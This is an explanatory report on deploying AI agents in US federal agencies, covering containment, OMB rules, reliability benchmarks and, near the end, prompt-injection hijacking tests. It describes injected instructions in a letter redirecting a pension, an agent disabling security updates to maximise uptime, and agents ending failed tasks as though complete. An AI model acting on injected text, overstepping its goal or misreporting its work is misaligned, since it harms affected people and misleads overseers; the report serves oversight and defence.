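# Deploying AI agents quickly in the US federal government while containing their failures

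## What federal AI agents do and what containing a failure means

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. US federal agencies began using agents in 2025 and 2026 for work including tax cases, trademark filings and military reporting. The budget office's 2025 inventory, which covers all kinds of AI and not just agents, listed 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's total, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026).

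Officials who deploy agents face conflicting advice. In the first half of 2026, Pentagon leaders pressed for mission speed, which means deploying as fast as an agency's mission requires instead of at the pace of its usual approval cycles. Security agencies in the United States and four allied countries have meanwhile advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to plan for unexpected behaviour.

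### One task, with a chatbot and with an agent

In a hypothetical case, a retired civil servant has changed banks and writes to ask the agency that pays her pension to send the money to her new account.

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to answer text with text. It could tell someone asking about her pension which form to fill in. If it names the wrong form, her pension is unaffected until she or a clerk acts on the answer.

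An agent can make the change. The model at its centre receives her letter along with standing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions in other software. One tool looks up a payee's record, another checks that a bank's routing number exists, and a third writes new account details. The model cannot run these tools itself. It writes text that names a tool and the values to give it, and a surrounding program runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls that program the harness and says that an agent differs from a model that answers a prompt because it plans, acts and observes the outcome in a loop. In the pension case the loop might run five times: find the record, check the routing number, write the new details, read the record back, close the case.

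Memory holds the results of earlier steps and, in some systems, notes from earlier cases. Credentials are the keys or tokens that the harness presents to the payment system, and they determine whether the change goes through. The payment system can verify that a credential is valid and carries write permission, but not that the model read the letter correctly.

If the same hypothetical agent handled the whole queue of letters, it could change bank details in a federal payment system 600 times an hour, or once every six seconds.

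### Agents already at work

The uses agencies have announced are more modest. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was rolling out Salesforce agent software in its Office of Chief Counsel, its Office of Appeals and its taxpayer advocate's service. The agents summarise cases and search files. Paul Tatum, an executive at Salesforce, which sells the software, said the agents may not make final decisions or pay out funds. In the second half of 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered all its employees optional agent tools to help with tasks including pre-market reviews and inspections.

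On 19 March 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office announced Class ACT, an agent that sorts trademark applications into international classes and adds the codes that make logos searchable. Staff used to do this by hand, and a surge in applications had slowed the work. According to USPTO (2026), Class ACT cut the time from five months to five minutes. People still review the results, but examining attorneys and the public benefit from them "almost instantly", so a wrong code may well be in use before anyone reviews it. By the summer Class ACT had analysed 250,000 applications, according to USPTO's *Head of the class*. Neither announcement gave an error rate. At an illustrative rate of 1%, 2,500 applications would contain a mistake.

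Military units build agents too. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said on 6 November 2026 that an agent developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. His account, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, gave no figure for the quality of the work. By July 2026 the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform supported more than 100,000 custom agents, according to remarks by the department's chief digital and AI officer reported in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). That total gives little indication of how much those agents can change.

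None of these announcements describes an agent that moves money. The pension agent does move money, so it is useful for seeing where the risk lies.

### Containment and what it limits

Containment means limiting how far a failure's effects can spread and how long they can last. The blast radius is everything a failing agent could change, disclose or damage with the access it holds. It depends on the agent's access and has little to do with its assignment. If the pension agent's credential opens every payee's record, all of those records are in the blast radius, even when only forty letters are in the queue.

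The usual way to limit the damage a failure can do is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the example of a calendar bot with too much access, which can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A well-confined pension agent would hold a credential that can write only to the account and routing fields, only for payees with an open request, and only until the case closes.

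That would protect everyone except the people who had written in. Suppose a fault in the agent's memory carries each account number over into the next payee's case, so that every pensioner's record ends up with a stranger's account. Each change falls within the agent's permissions, and the errors accumulate until somebody stops the agent. At 600 records an hour, it makes 100 wrong changes in ten minutes and 4,800 in an eight-hour day. If the fault starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, 37,200 records are wrong.

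An action is reversible if people can fully undo its effects, with an acceptable amount of time and money, after they find it to be wrong. A changed record usually qualifies if the system kept the old value, but the work required varies. If every change since nine in the morning is wrong in the same way, one script can restore all the records. If good and bad changes are mixed together, someone has to compare each record with its letter. At five minutes each, checking the 5,400 changes made by six in the evening would take 450 hours.

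If the payment run starts at six, the money will be in strangers' accounts at other banks after that. The agency can ask for it back and may recover some of it, but cannot simply take it. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility", meaning that once an action crosses from one organisation into another, the first cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy takes as long as people or legal processes take. The pensioner has also missed a payment, and restoring her record does not pay the late fee on her rent. If the agent sent out confirmation letters with the wrong account numbers, the agency cannot take back what the recipients have read.

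So an edit that can be reversed at noon can be impossible to fully repair by seven. If an agency delayed every payment run by a day, it would have an extra day to find faults, but everyone whose details were correct would wait a day longer for their money.

### Two meanings of "repeatable"

People who ask for agents to be repeatable may want one of two things. One is consistency, or how reliably an agent succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task, as distinct from its average success rate. Reid and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than capability in many settings. An agent that handles a given letter correctly 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of handling it correctly all ten times in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599).

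The other is a repeatable failure, which investigators can reproduce from records so that they can find its cause and test the fix. Sending the pension agent the same letter again may not reproduce the failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because a model's output is partly random and because the surrounding context and inputs vary. Investigators therefore need a sequential record of the agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and observations, which Reid and colleagues call a trace. They would also want to know which version of the model was running and what the payee's record contained at the time.

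An agent can do well on one count and badly on the other. The carry-over fault happens every time, which is disastrous for pensioners but makes it easier to diagnose. A fault that happens once in 5,000 letters has little effect on the average, but without a good trace, investigators may never see it recur.

### Authorizing a system whose actions nobody can list

Before a federal agency puts an information system into service, a senior official has to grant an authorization to operate (ATO), which formally accepts the security risk of running it. The system's owners document what it does, what data it holds and which safeguards protect it. Assessors test the safeguards and write down the weaknesses. The official then weighs the remaining risk against the agency's need for the system, and signs, signs with conditions or refuses. Signing puts the official on record by name as having judged the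 risk worth taking, but doesn't certify that the system is safe. The documents can be very long, and the Pentagon is piloting agents to produce some of them, according to Edwards. That could shorten the wait for a signature, but the official would still have to judge the risk.

Ordinary payment software suits this process fairly well. Its developers wrote each path through the program, so an assessor can test its functions from a list. An assessor has no such list for an agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a short survey for the Defense Department, adopts a definition of agentic systems as ones that act towards goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

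An assessor can still list an agent's tools and permissions, but no test team can run every combination of them. An agent with ten tools that takes eight steps can call them in 100 million different orders (ten to the eighth power), even without counting the values it might put into each call. Most of those sequences are useless and many are harmless, but harm can come from a combination of steps that each look acceptable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because updates require restarts. The agent's inputs are also open-ended. For example, a letter to the pension agency could contain prompt injection, which is text that the agent treats as an instruction although it comes from the material the agent is reading.

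A fair objection is that agencies already manage employees, whose actions nobody can list in advance either. They restrict what a clerk's login can reach, require a second person for consequential payments and audit the results. Reid and colleagues accept much of this comparison and recommend extending those practices to agents, but they think it fails in two respects. An agent's errors can spread faster than a person can step in, and a flaw in one design appears in every copy an organisation runs. Dismissal and liability also deter careless employees but do not deter software.

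The comparison supports authorizing an agent by setting limits on what it may do, as agencies do with staff, because its possible behaviours cannot all be listed. It gives no reason to think that limits suited to a clerk will suit an agent.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a repeated error

Delay also harms people, and that harm doesn't appear in incident reports. While the pensioner's letter sits in a queue for three weeks, her payment may go to an account she has closed. Trademark applicants waited months for a step that the agency now says takes minutes. The IRS shrank from 100,000 employees to about 75,000 during 2025 without a matching drop in work. Rob Fitzpatrick, a senior lawyer there who had at first resisted using AI, told Axios that it would now be "negligence" not to use such tools when his office faces private law firms. Manual processing also produces errors, as when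 tired clerks transpose digits. On this view, agencies should compare an AI agent with today's backlog and error rate, because waiting for a flawless system prolongs both.

The case for caution is that an agent's mistake can spoil far more records than a clerk's. A clerk who made the carry-over mistake at twelve letters an hour would spoil about a hundred records in a day, and the clerk's colleagues would not be making the same mistake. The agent spoils 4,800 in a day, and ten copies of it spoil 48,000, all in the same way. Better average accuracy does not remove this risk, because an agent can outperform the clerks for months and then do more damage in an afternoon than they did in a year. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

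Much of the time an agent saves comes from taking people out of the individual steps. Human approval, a requirement that a person accept each proposed action before the agent carries it out, puts people back into those steps. If an agent makes 600 changes an hour, a lone reviewer has six seconds for each one. If a proper check takes two minutes, the agency needs twenty reviewers working without a break to keep up with one agent.

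## Federal rules for AI in agencies, 2024 to 2026

An official who signs an AI agent's authorization to operate applies security rules that cover every federal information system. Since 2024, agencies have also had to follow rules specific to AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues these rules as memorandums to agency heads.

Shalanda Young, President Biden's budget director, signed the first of these rules, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), directed agencies to adopt AI while managing its risks. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of its AI uses and identify those that could affect people's safety or rights, according to the law firm Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial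 Intelligence* (2024). Those uses had to meet minimum practices by 1 December 2024. Agencies that expected to miss the deadline had until 15 October to request an extension, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

On 3 April 2025 President Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The safeguards changed less than the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) suggested when it presented the new memo as a break with a "risk-averse approach". Vought kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and many of the minimum practices, and merged the safety and rights labels into a single label, high-impact AI. He gave agencies 365 days to comply and included no procedure for extensions.

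### How a use becomes high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six areas: civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs; access to critical government resources or services; human health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

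So an agency has to consider what the decision affects and how much it rests on the AI. A program that helps decide a benefits claim can fall outside the high-impact category if its output isn't a principal basis for the result. Vought wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

He also listed 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, moving robots that could seriously injure someone, deciding whether people remain eligible for benefits, and screening job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption if an appropriate official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of that finding, and the chief AI officer can overrule it at any time.

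The pension agent from the previous section is not clearly on the list, since changing bank details doesn't decide anyone's eligibility, but it fits the general definition. The agent's output is the new entry in the payment record, nobody else makes the decision, and the pensioner's access to her money depends on it. An older script that copied account numbers by fixed rules would be exempt, because Vought excluded software that only follows rules written by people.

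### The seven minimum practices

Vought set seven requirements for each high-impact use:

1. Pre-deployment testing. The agency tests the AI in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and prepares plans to reduce the risks. If it cannot see a vendor's code or model, it can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
2. An impact assessment. The agency records the AI's purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer who took no part in development comments on it, and the person accepting the risk signs it.
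3. Ongoing monitoring. The agency runs tests and periodic human reviews, where feasible, to catch harmful effects, unforeseen circumstances and changes in the system or its surroundings.
4. Training. The people who operate the AI learn to interpret its output, act on it and manage its risks.
5. Human oversight, intervention and accountability. The agency provides a level suitable for the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
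6. Remedies or appeals. People affected by a decision can get a timely human review and, when appropriate, appeal. The agency may extend an existing appeals process to cover the AI.
7. Feedback. Users and the public can comment on the use, where appropriate, and the agency takes account of their comments.

These requirements set no maximum error rate, no sample size and no interval between reviews, so their effect depends on what each agency chooses. If testers gave the pension agent one letter at a time and cleared its memory after each, they would never see the fault that carries an account number into the next case. If reviewers then sampled its work every Friday afternoon, the agent could make 24,000 wrong changes in a 40-hour week before they looked.

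The agency could add a better fail-safe at little cost by making the surrounding software stop after every 50 changes until a clerk had checked a few of them against the letters. The carry-over fault would then spoil about 50 records. M-25-21 does not prevent this, but an agency could also decide that a weekly review was suitable oversight.

The practices also do not require a human to approve every action. Vought gave the example of a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm and so cannot wait for a person. The agency must still work out who is accountable for it. Appeals help one person at a time, and only after something has gone wrong. The pensioner could have her record corrected, but her appeal would not stop the agent from changing the next person's record.

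### Waivers and pilots

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the seven practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting, then find in writing that compliance would either increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights or unacceptably delay critical agency work. Vought barred chief AI officers from delegating this power. They must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.

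Deciding that a use isn't high-impact is easier than getting a waiver. An appropriate official writes the justification, the budget office sees it if it asks, and none of the seven practices apply. An agency that finds the practices burdensome therefore has more reason to dispute the high-impact label than to seek a waiver.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to choose. The agency must apply the minimum practices where practicable.

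This is a simple form of staged deployment, in which an agency widens a system's users, access or authority in steps and requires evidence before each one. Here the steps are the pilot and full use, and the tests and the impact assessment supply the evidence between them. The exemption makes sense because some faults show up only in real work, and a small trial can reveal them with little harm. But Vought did not define "limited" or tie the exemption to what the AI can reach. If the pension agency ran a three-week pilot on letters from 200 volunteers but gave the AI a credential that opened every payee's record, a failure could expose the records of many people who had never agreed to take part.

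### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the seven practices for each high-impact use or stop using the AI. On 14 April the budget office published the completed 2025 inventory, which listed 3,611 uses. Agencies had labelled 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Many were not yet in service. Across the whole inventory, agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

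The budget office's inventory doesn't show how many AI uses agencies brought into compliance by the deadline. The best evidence comes from FedScoop, a federal technology news site, which asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that their progress varied widely.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
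| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; had paused or discontinued any that fell short, but gave no number |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, with monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for its other two |
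| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records system; one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements |
| Energy | Removed the label from two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |

The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update. Homeland Security's uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and match their faces against a database.

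These reports identify five high-impact uses that agencies stopped or pulled back, four at Veterans Affairs and one at State. The true number is probably higher, because Labor and NASA gave no number. M-25-21 did not provide for formal extensions, so agencies that had not finished were late. FedScoop found one active waiver, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool did not need one, because the Energy Department had classified it as not high-impact.

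Reclassification was far more common. The inventory listed 110 uses that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of those decisions may be right, but outsiders can rarely tell. The published descriptions are typically a single sentence, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, and agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently.

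None of the published totals shows how many uses were agents. Agencies and reporters sorted the entries by function, such as summarising text, predicting outcomes or running a chatbot, but a tool listed as summarising text might also be able to change files. One high-impact entry at Veterans Affairs is a network security tool "w/ Automated Enforcement", which suggests that it acts on what it finds. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, so every figure above excludes the more than 100,000 custom agents on the department's GenAI.mil platform.

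The growth in the inventory is hard to interpret. Government Executive put the increase over 2024 at 105% and FedScoop put it at nearly 70%, apparently because they used different 2024 totals. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting rather than in actual use.

### How classification works in hiring

Filling a federal job takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained how it thought agencies should apply the high-impact label. In Starr's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer partly blamed the slow uptake of AI on agencies that treated every use in hiring as high-impact. He argued that a personnel officer who tries a new tool risks being accused of misuse, while others in the agency benefit from faster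 hiring.

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) named four uses that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related documents, helping officials evaluate applicants, checking a file for gaps before a final offer, and analysing completed hiring in aggregate. Each use has conditions. When AI helps evaluate applicants, an official must review the whole application, make the decision on that basis and justify it from the record. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without checking the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, regardless of its written procedure.

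Suppose two personnel offices buy the same screening tool, give it the same access and each receive 400 applications. In the first office, specialists read every application alongside the AI's summary and record their own reasons. In the second, a specialist skims the AI's list and approves it. Only the second office must follow the seven minimum practices. The first must still check that the tool applies veterans' preference correctly, protects applicants' data and leaves an auditable record, because those duties come from other laws and rules.

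At 15 minutes per application, the first office spends 100 hours reading. The tool may shorten that by pointing to the relevant lines, but the office keeps its exemption only while its specialists do much of the work that the tool could have spared them. If the office loses half its staff and the rest start approving summaries without reading them, the use becomes high-impact even though the software has not changed. Kupor's model wording for agencies includes a promise to revisit the classification if audits show that the review is not working, but agencies do not have to adopt this wording.

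Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions. But he objected, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, had earlier told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision process at all.

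Friedler's test would be simpler to apply, but it would cover many minor tools and add to the caution that Starr complained about. Kupor's test is stricter than it looks, since a token review does not count. Its weakness is that it depends on how carefully people read, and the agency judges that for itself.

### Where the rules fit agents badly

M-25-21 does not mention AI agents. Its safeguards apply to use cases, the particular purposes for which an agency uses AI, but the harm an AI agent can do also depends on what it can access and what actions it can take.

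A second agent at the pension agency might only summarise letters for clerks, who read each letter themselves and make the changes. On Kupor's reasoning, this use would probably not be high-impact. (His memo covers hiring, but the definition he was interpreting applies everywhere.) But if the developers saved time by giving this agent the same broad credential as other software in the office, it could edit any payee's record, and a letter containing a prompt injection could lead it to redirect somebody's pension. The agent that changes bank details would need all seven practices even if its credential were confined to two fields and to open requests, so the agent that could do more damage would have fewer AI safeguards.

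A careful official could avoid this. Vought told agencies to consider an AI's potential risks when they classify it, including risks from deliberate manipulation. The agency also needs an ATO for the system however it classifies the AI, and the assessors should ask why a summarising tool can write to payment records. M-25-21 leaves that process in place and calls for agencies to update it for AI. But the AI and security approvals are separate, and different people may sign them. The person who accepts the AI risk may be judging a harmless purpose, while the person who accepts the security risk may be judging a credential that the office has used for years.

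Changes after approval raise a similar problem. Under M-25-21, an agency must reassess a high-impact system after a significant modification, such as a new function that meaningfully alters its effects. Giving an agent a tool that issues payments would surely qualify. The requirement is less clear when an agency approves a product that employees use to build their own agents. One of the two Oak Ridge uses that lost the high-impact label was Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. The label may well have been wrong for the product as a whole, but an agent built with it could still control something important.

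The practices Vought required also omit some controls that agents need, such as least privilege, reversible actions and a record of each tool call. An agency could adopt all of these as part of its oversight, and general security rules may require some of them. Monitoring should be traceable "where possible", but an agency could meet that requirement without keeping enough detail to reproduce a failure.

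The budget office has since issued other relevant memorandums. One from December 2025 covers political neutrality in language models (Government Executive, 2025), and M-26-05, from January 2026, covers software and hardware security. Neither sets rules for agents. Writing in late August 2026, Kupor treated the April 2025 text of M-25-21 as controlling. No amendment to it or agent-specific memorandum from the budget office was known by then, though it is less certain whether one appeared in the last months of the year.

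## Tests of agent reliability, 2025 to 2026

M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate, so each agency has to decide how many failures it can accept. To decide, it needs to know an agent's average success rate, whether the failures are limited to a few kinds of case or could occur in any, and whether anyone would notice them.

### How small error rates add up

If an agent takes 50 steps on a task and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 50 right about 61% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). To finish 99% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time. The same calculation applies to repeating a whole task. An agent that does a task correctly 90% of the time will get eight out of eight runs right about 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.430).

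Both results assume independence, meaning a failure at one step or in one run does not change the chance of failure in the next. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a proposed set of stress tests for agents, states this assumption for the repeated-run formula and notes that real runs often deviate from it.

Within a task, the deviation can go in either direction. If the pension agent opens the wrong payee's record at step two, it may carry out every later step correctly, but on the wrong record. However, an agent that receives an error message can try again, so one failed step doesn't necessarily make the task fail.

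An average can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the pension agent handles 90% of letters correctly. It may have a one-in-ten chance of getting any letter wrong on each reading. Or it may always get typed letters right and handwritten ones wrong, with one letter in ten handwritten. If testers gave it every letter eight times, it would handle about 43% of the letters correctly every time in the first case and 90% in the second. The second case is also much easier to manage, because the agency can send handwritten letters to a clerk.

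Testers cannot tell these two agents apart by running each task once. Yet published scores too often rest on a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which reports on 500 tasks run ten times each.

### Longer tasks at 50% and at 80%

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the research nonprofit updates as it tests new models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It runs an agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both are measured in human working time, though agents typically work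 several times faster.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. METR would therefore expect the agent to fail about half of the tasks that take a person two working days, and about a fifth of those that take a person three hours.

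An agent with that record can still save an agency time if people check its work before it takes effect. Suppose checking a result takes a third as long as doing the work, the checkers catch every failure, and staff redo the failed tasks themselves. The agency then saves about 47% of the staff time if the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and about 17% if it succeeds on half. If the checkers miss some failures, or the agent acts before they look, the agency also has to deal with the damage.

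Work that nobody checks needs a success rate far above 80%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A rough extrapolation from Mythos Preview's 50% and 80% horizons, assuming a logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale, gives a horizon of about half an hour for 95% success and about four minutes for 99%. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and both of those times are shorter.

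METR notes that doing 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Likewise, processing the pension agency's daily queue of 4,800 letters is a task that takes a clerk about five minutes, done 4,800 times. An agent with a 99% success rate would get 48 of them wrong. The agency would gain little from an agent that can handle longer, harder tasks unless it also made fewer mistakes on easy ones.

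METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few tasks of that length. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The human completion times come from people new to the project, so an experienced official might finish a comparable task sooner. An agency therefore cannot determine its own error rate from METR's chart.

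METR's results also show that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks.

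### Repeated runs of office and customer-service tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and four universities, reports the test closest to routine agency work. The researchers tested 18 models on 507 tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The tasks cover online retail, travel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. In a typical task, a customer wants a refund on part of an order, or an employee wants access to an application.

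Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the company's fictional records. The agent has tools for reading and changing them, and a written policy of about 900 to 3,700 words. Another language model plays the customer and reveals some facts only when the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the records with the required result. The attempt fails if a value is wrong, a change is missing, or the agent changed something it should not have.

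| Model | Average success | Tasks completed all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the agent would probably not have completed any task all 20 times. Its failures were instead concentrated in particular tasks, which helps an agency that can identify those tasks.

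Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average success rate, but Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on nearly twice as many tasks. An agency comparing only their averages would miss this difference. GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4, but it also succeeded in all 20 runs on far more tasks. Twenty successful runs are still only modest evidence that an agent will be reliable on a task it repeats thousands of times.

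Kimi-K3 completed about 94% of the tasks at least once. That could be useful where a program can test the result on a copy and try again, but much less so where each attempt changes a live pension record.

Li and colleagues also examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models to learn what a supervisor would have seen. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and then ended the conversation as though the work were complete. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. Incorrect values appeared in 78% of the failures, and unintended extra changes in 43%. An agency that watched only for crashes and error messages would miss most of these failures.

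In one failed attempt, an employee who had been promoted wanted edit access to a system he could only read. The agent confirmed that he qualified and tried to grant it, but the software returned an error because he already had an account, and the agent did not recover. This broad category of problem, in which an agent fails to recover after a tool reports an error or a search finds nothing, accounted for 96% of Opus 5's failures and 97% of Astra's.

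Agents recover from many errors, though. Opus 5 averaged about ten tool calls and 1.7 errors per attempt. If those errors had been spread at random and each had made its attempt fail, only about one attempt in six would have succeeded, but two in three did. The comparison is rough because errors probably cluster in failed attempts, but it shows why multiplying the success rates of individual steps can understate an agent's overall success rate.

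The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a federal office. Success varied widely by type of work, with Opus 5 averaging 81% on retail tasks and 50% on travel bookings. Most models ran at a medium reasoning setting, and the scores count technical breakdowns as failures, so a better-configured agent might do better. But agents might do worse with real pensioners, who misremember dates, change their minds and lose patience, than with the simulated customers, who were cooperative and kept to the same goal.

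In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents' reliability had improved as fast as their ability. They ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. An agency that writes its own tests could make similar errors and reject an agent for giving the right answer.

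Average success rose, but overall reliability improved only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Results still varied between runs when the researchers set the models' randomness setting to zero. Many models also did worse on reworded requests, although they handled simulated technical faults well. The pension agency would therefore need to run the same letter more than once and also test several wordings of each request.

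Newer models broke the rules of their tasks less often. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which matter to any agency that handles payments. The models' estimates of their own success became more accurate on average. On the general tasks, however, they improved little at identifying which of their answers were wrong, so an agency could not safely let such an agent decide which cases to pass to a clerk.

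Rabanser and colleagues score consistency differently from the all-20 count. They give full marks for consistency to an agent that always fails a task, because its result never varies. This separates reliability from ability, as they intended, but it doesn't measure how much work an agency can hand over. Their study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, and it used an AI model to judge rule violations.

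Their finding of slow progress may already be partly out of date, because they did not test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. In the Microsoft-led tests, Claude Opus 5 completed 241 tasks on every attempt, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 4.6. Astra completed 231 on every attempt, compared with 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had the higher average. These results come from one set of tasks, but they suggest that the newest models have become much more consistent. Still, neither Opus 5 nor Astra completed half the tasks on every attempt.

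Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system, because nobody reviews an autonomous system's work before it takes effect.

### Agents under prompt injection

The tests above measure ordinary mistakes. In prompt injection, an attacker looks for cases where an agent fails and can repeat them.

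In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model. The agent worked on ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, messaging and banking software. Some of the material it read contained hidden instructions to do something harmful. A test counted as a hijacking if the agent carried out the harmful task.

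The strongest attack known to the testers worked 11% of the time in the office setting. Specialists from the US and British institutes then developed new attacks for this model, and the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks they had held back for the test. An agency that tested only the known attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

CAISI also found that repeating an attack raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded at least once. Success rates again varied widely between tasks. CAISI advised testers to look at each task separately, because even a low success rate can be unacceptable if the result is a large theft of data.

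Those figures describe a model released in October 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones. More recently, CAISI, the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

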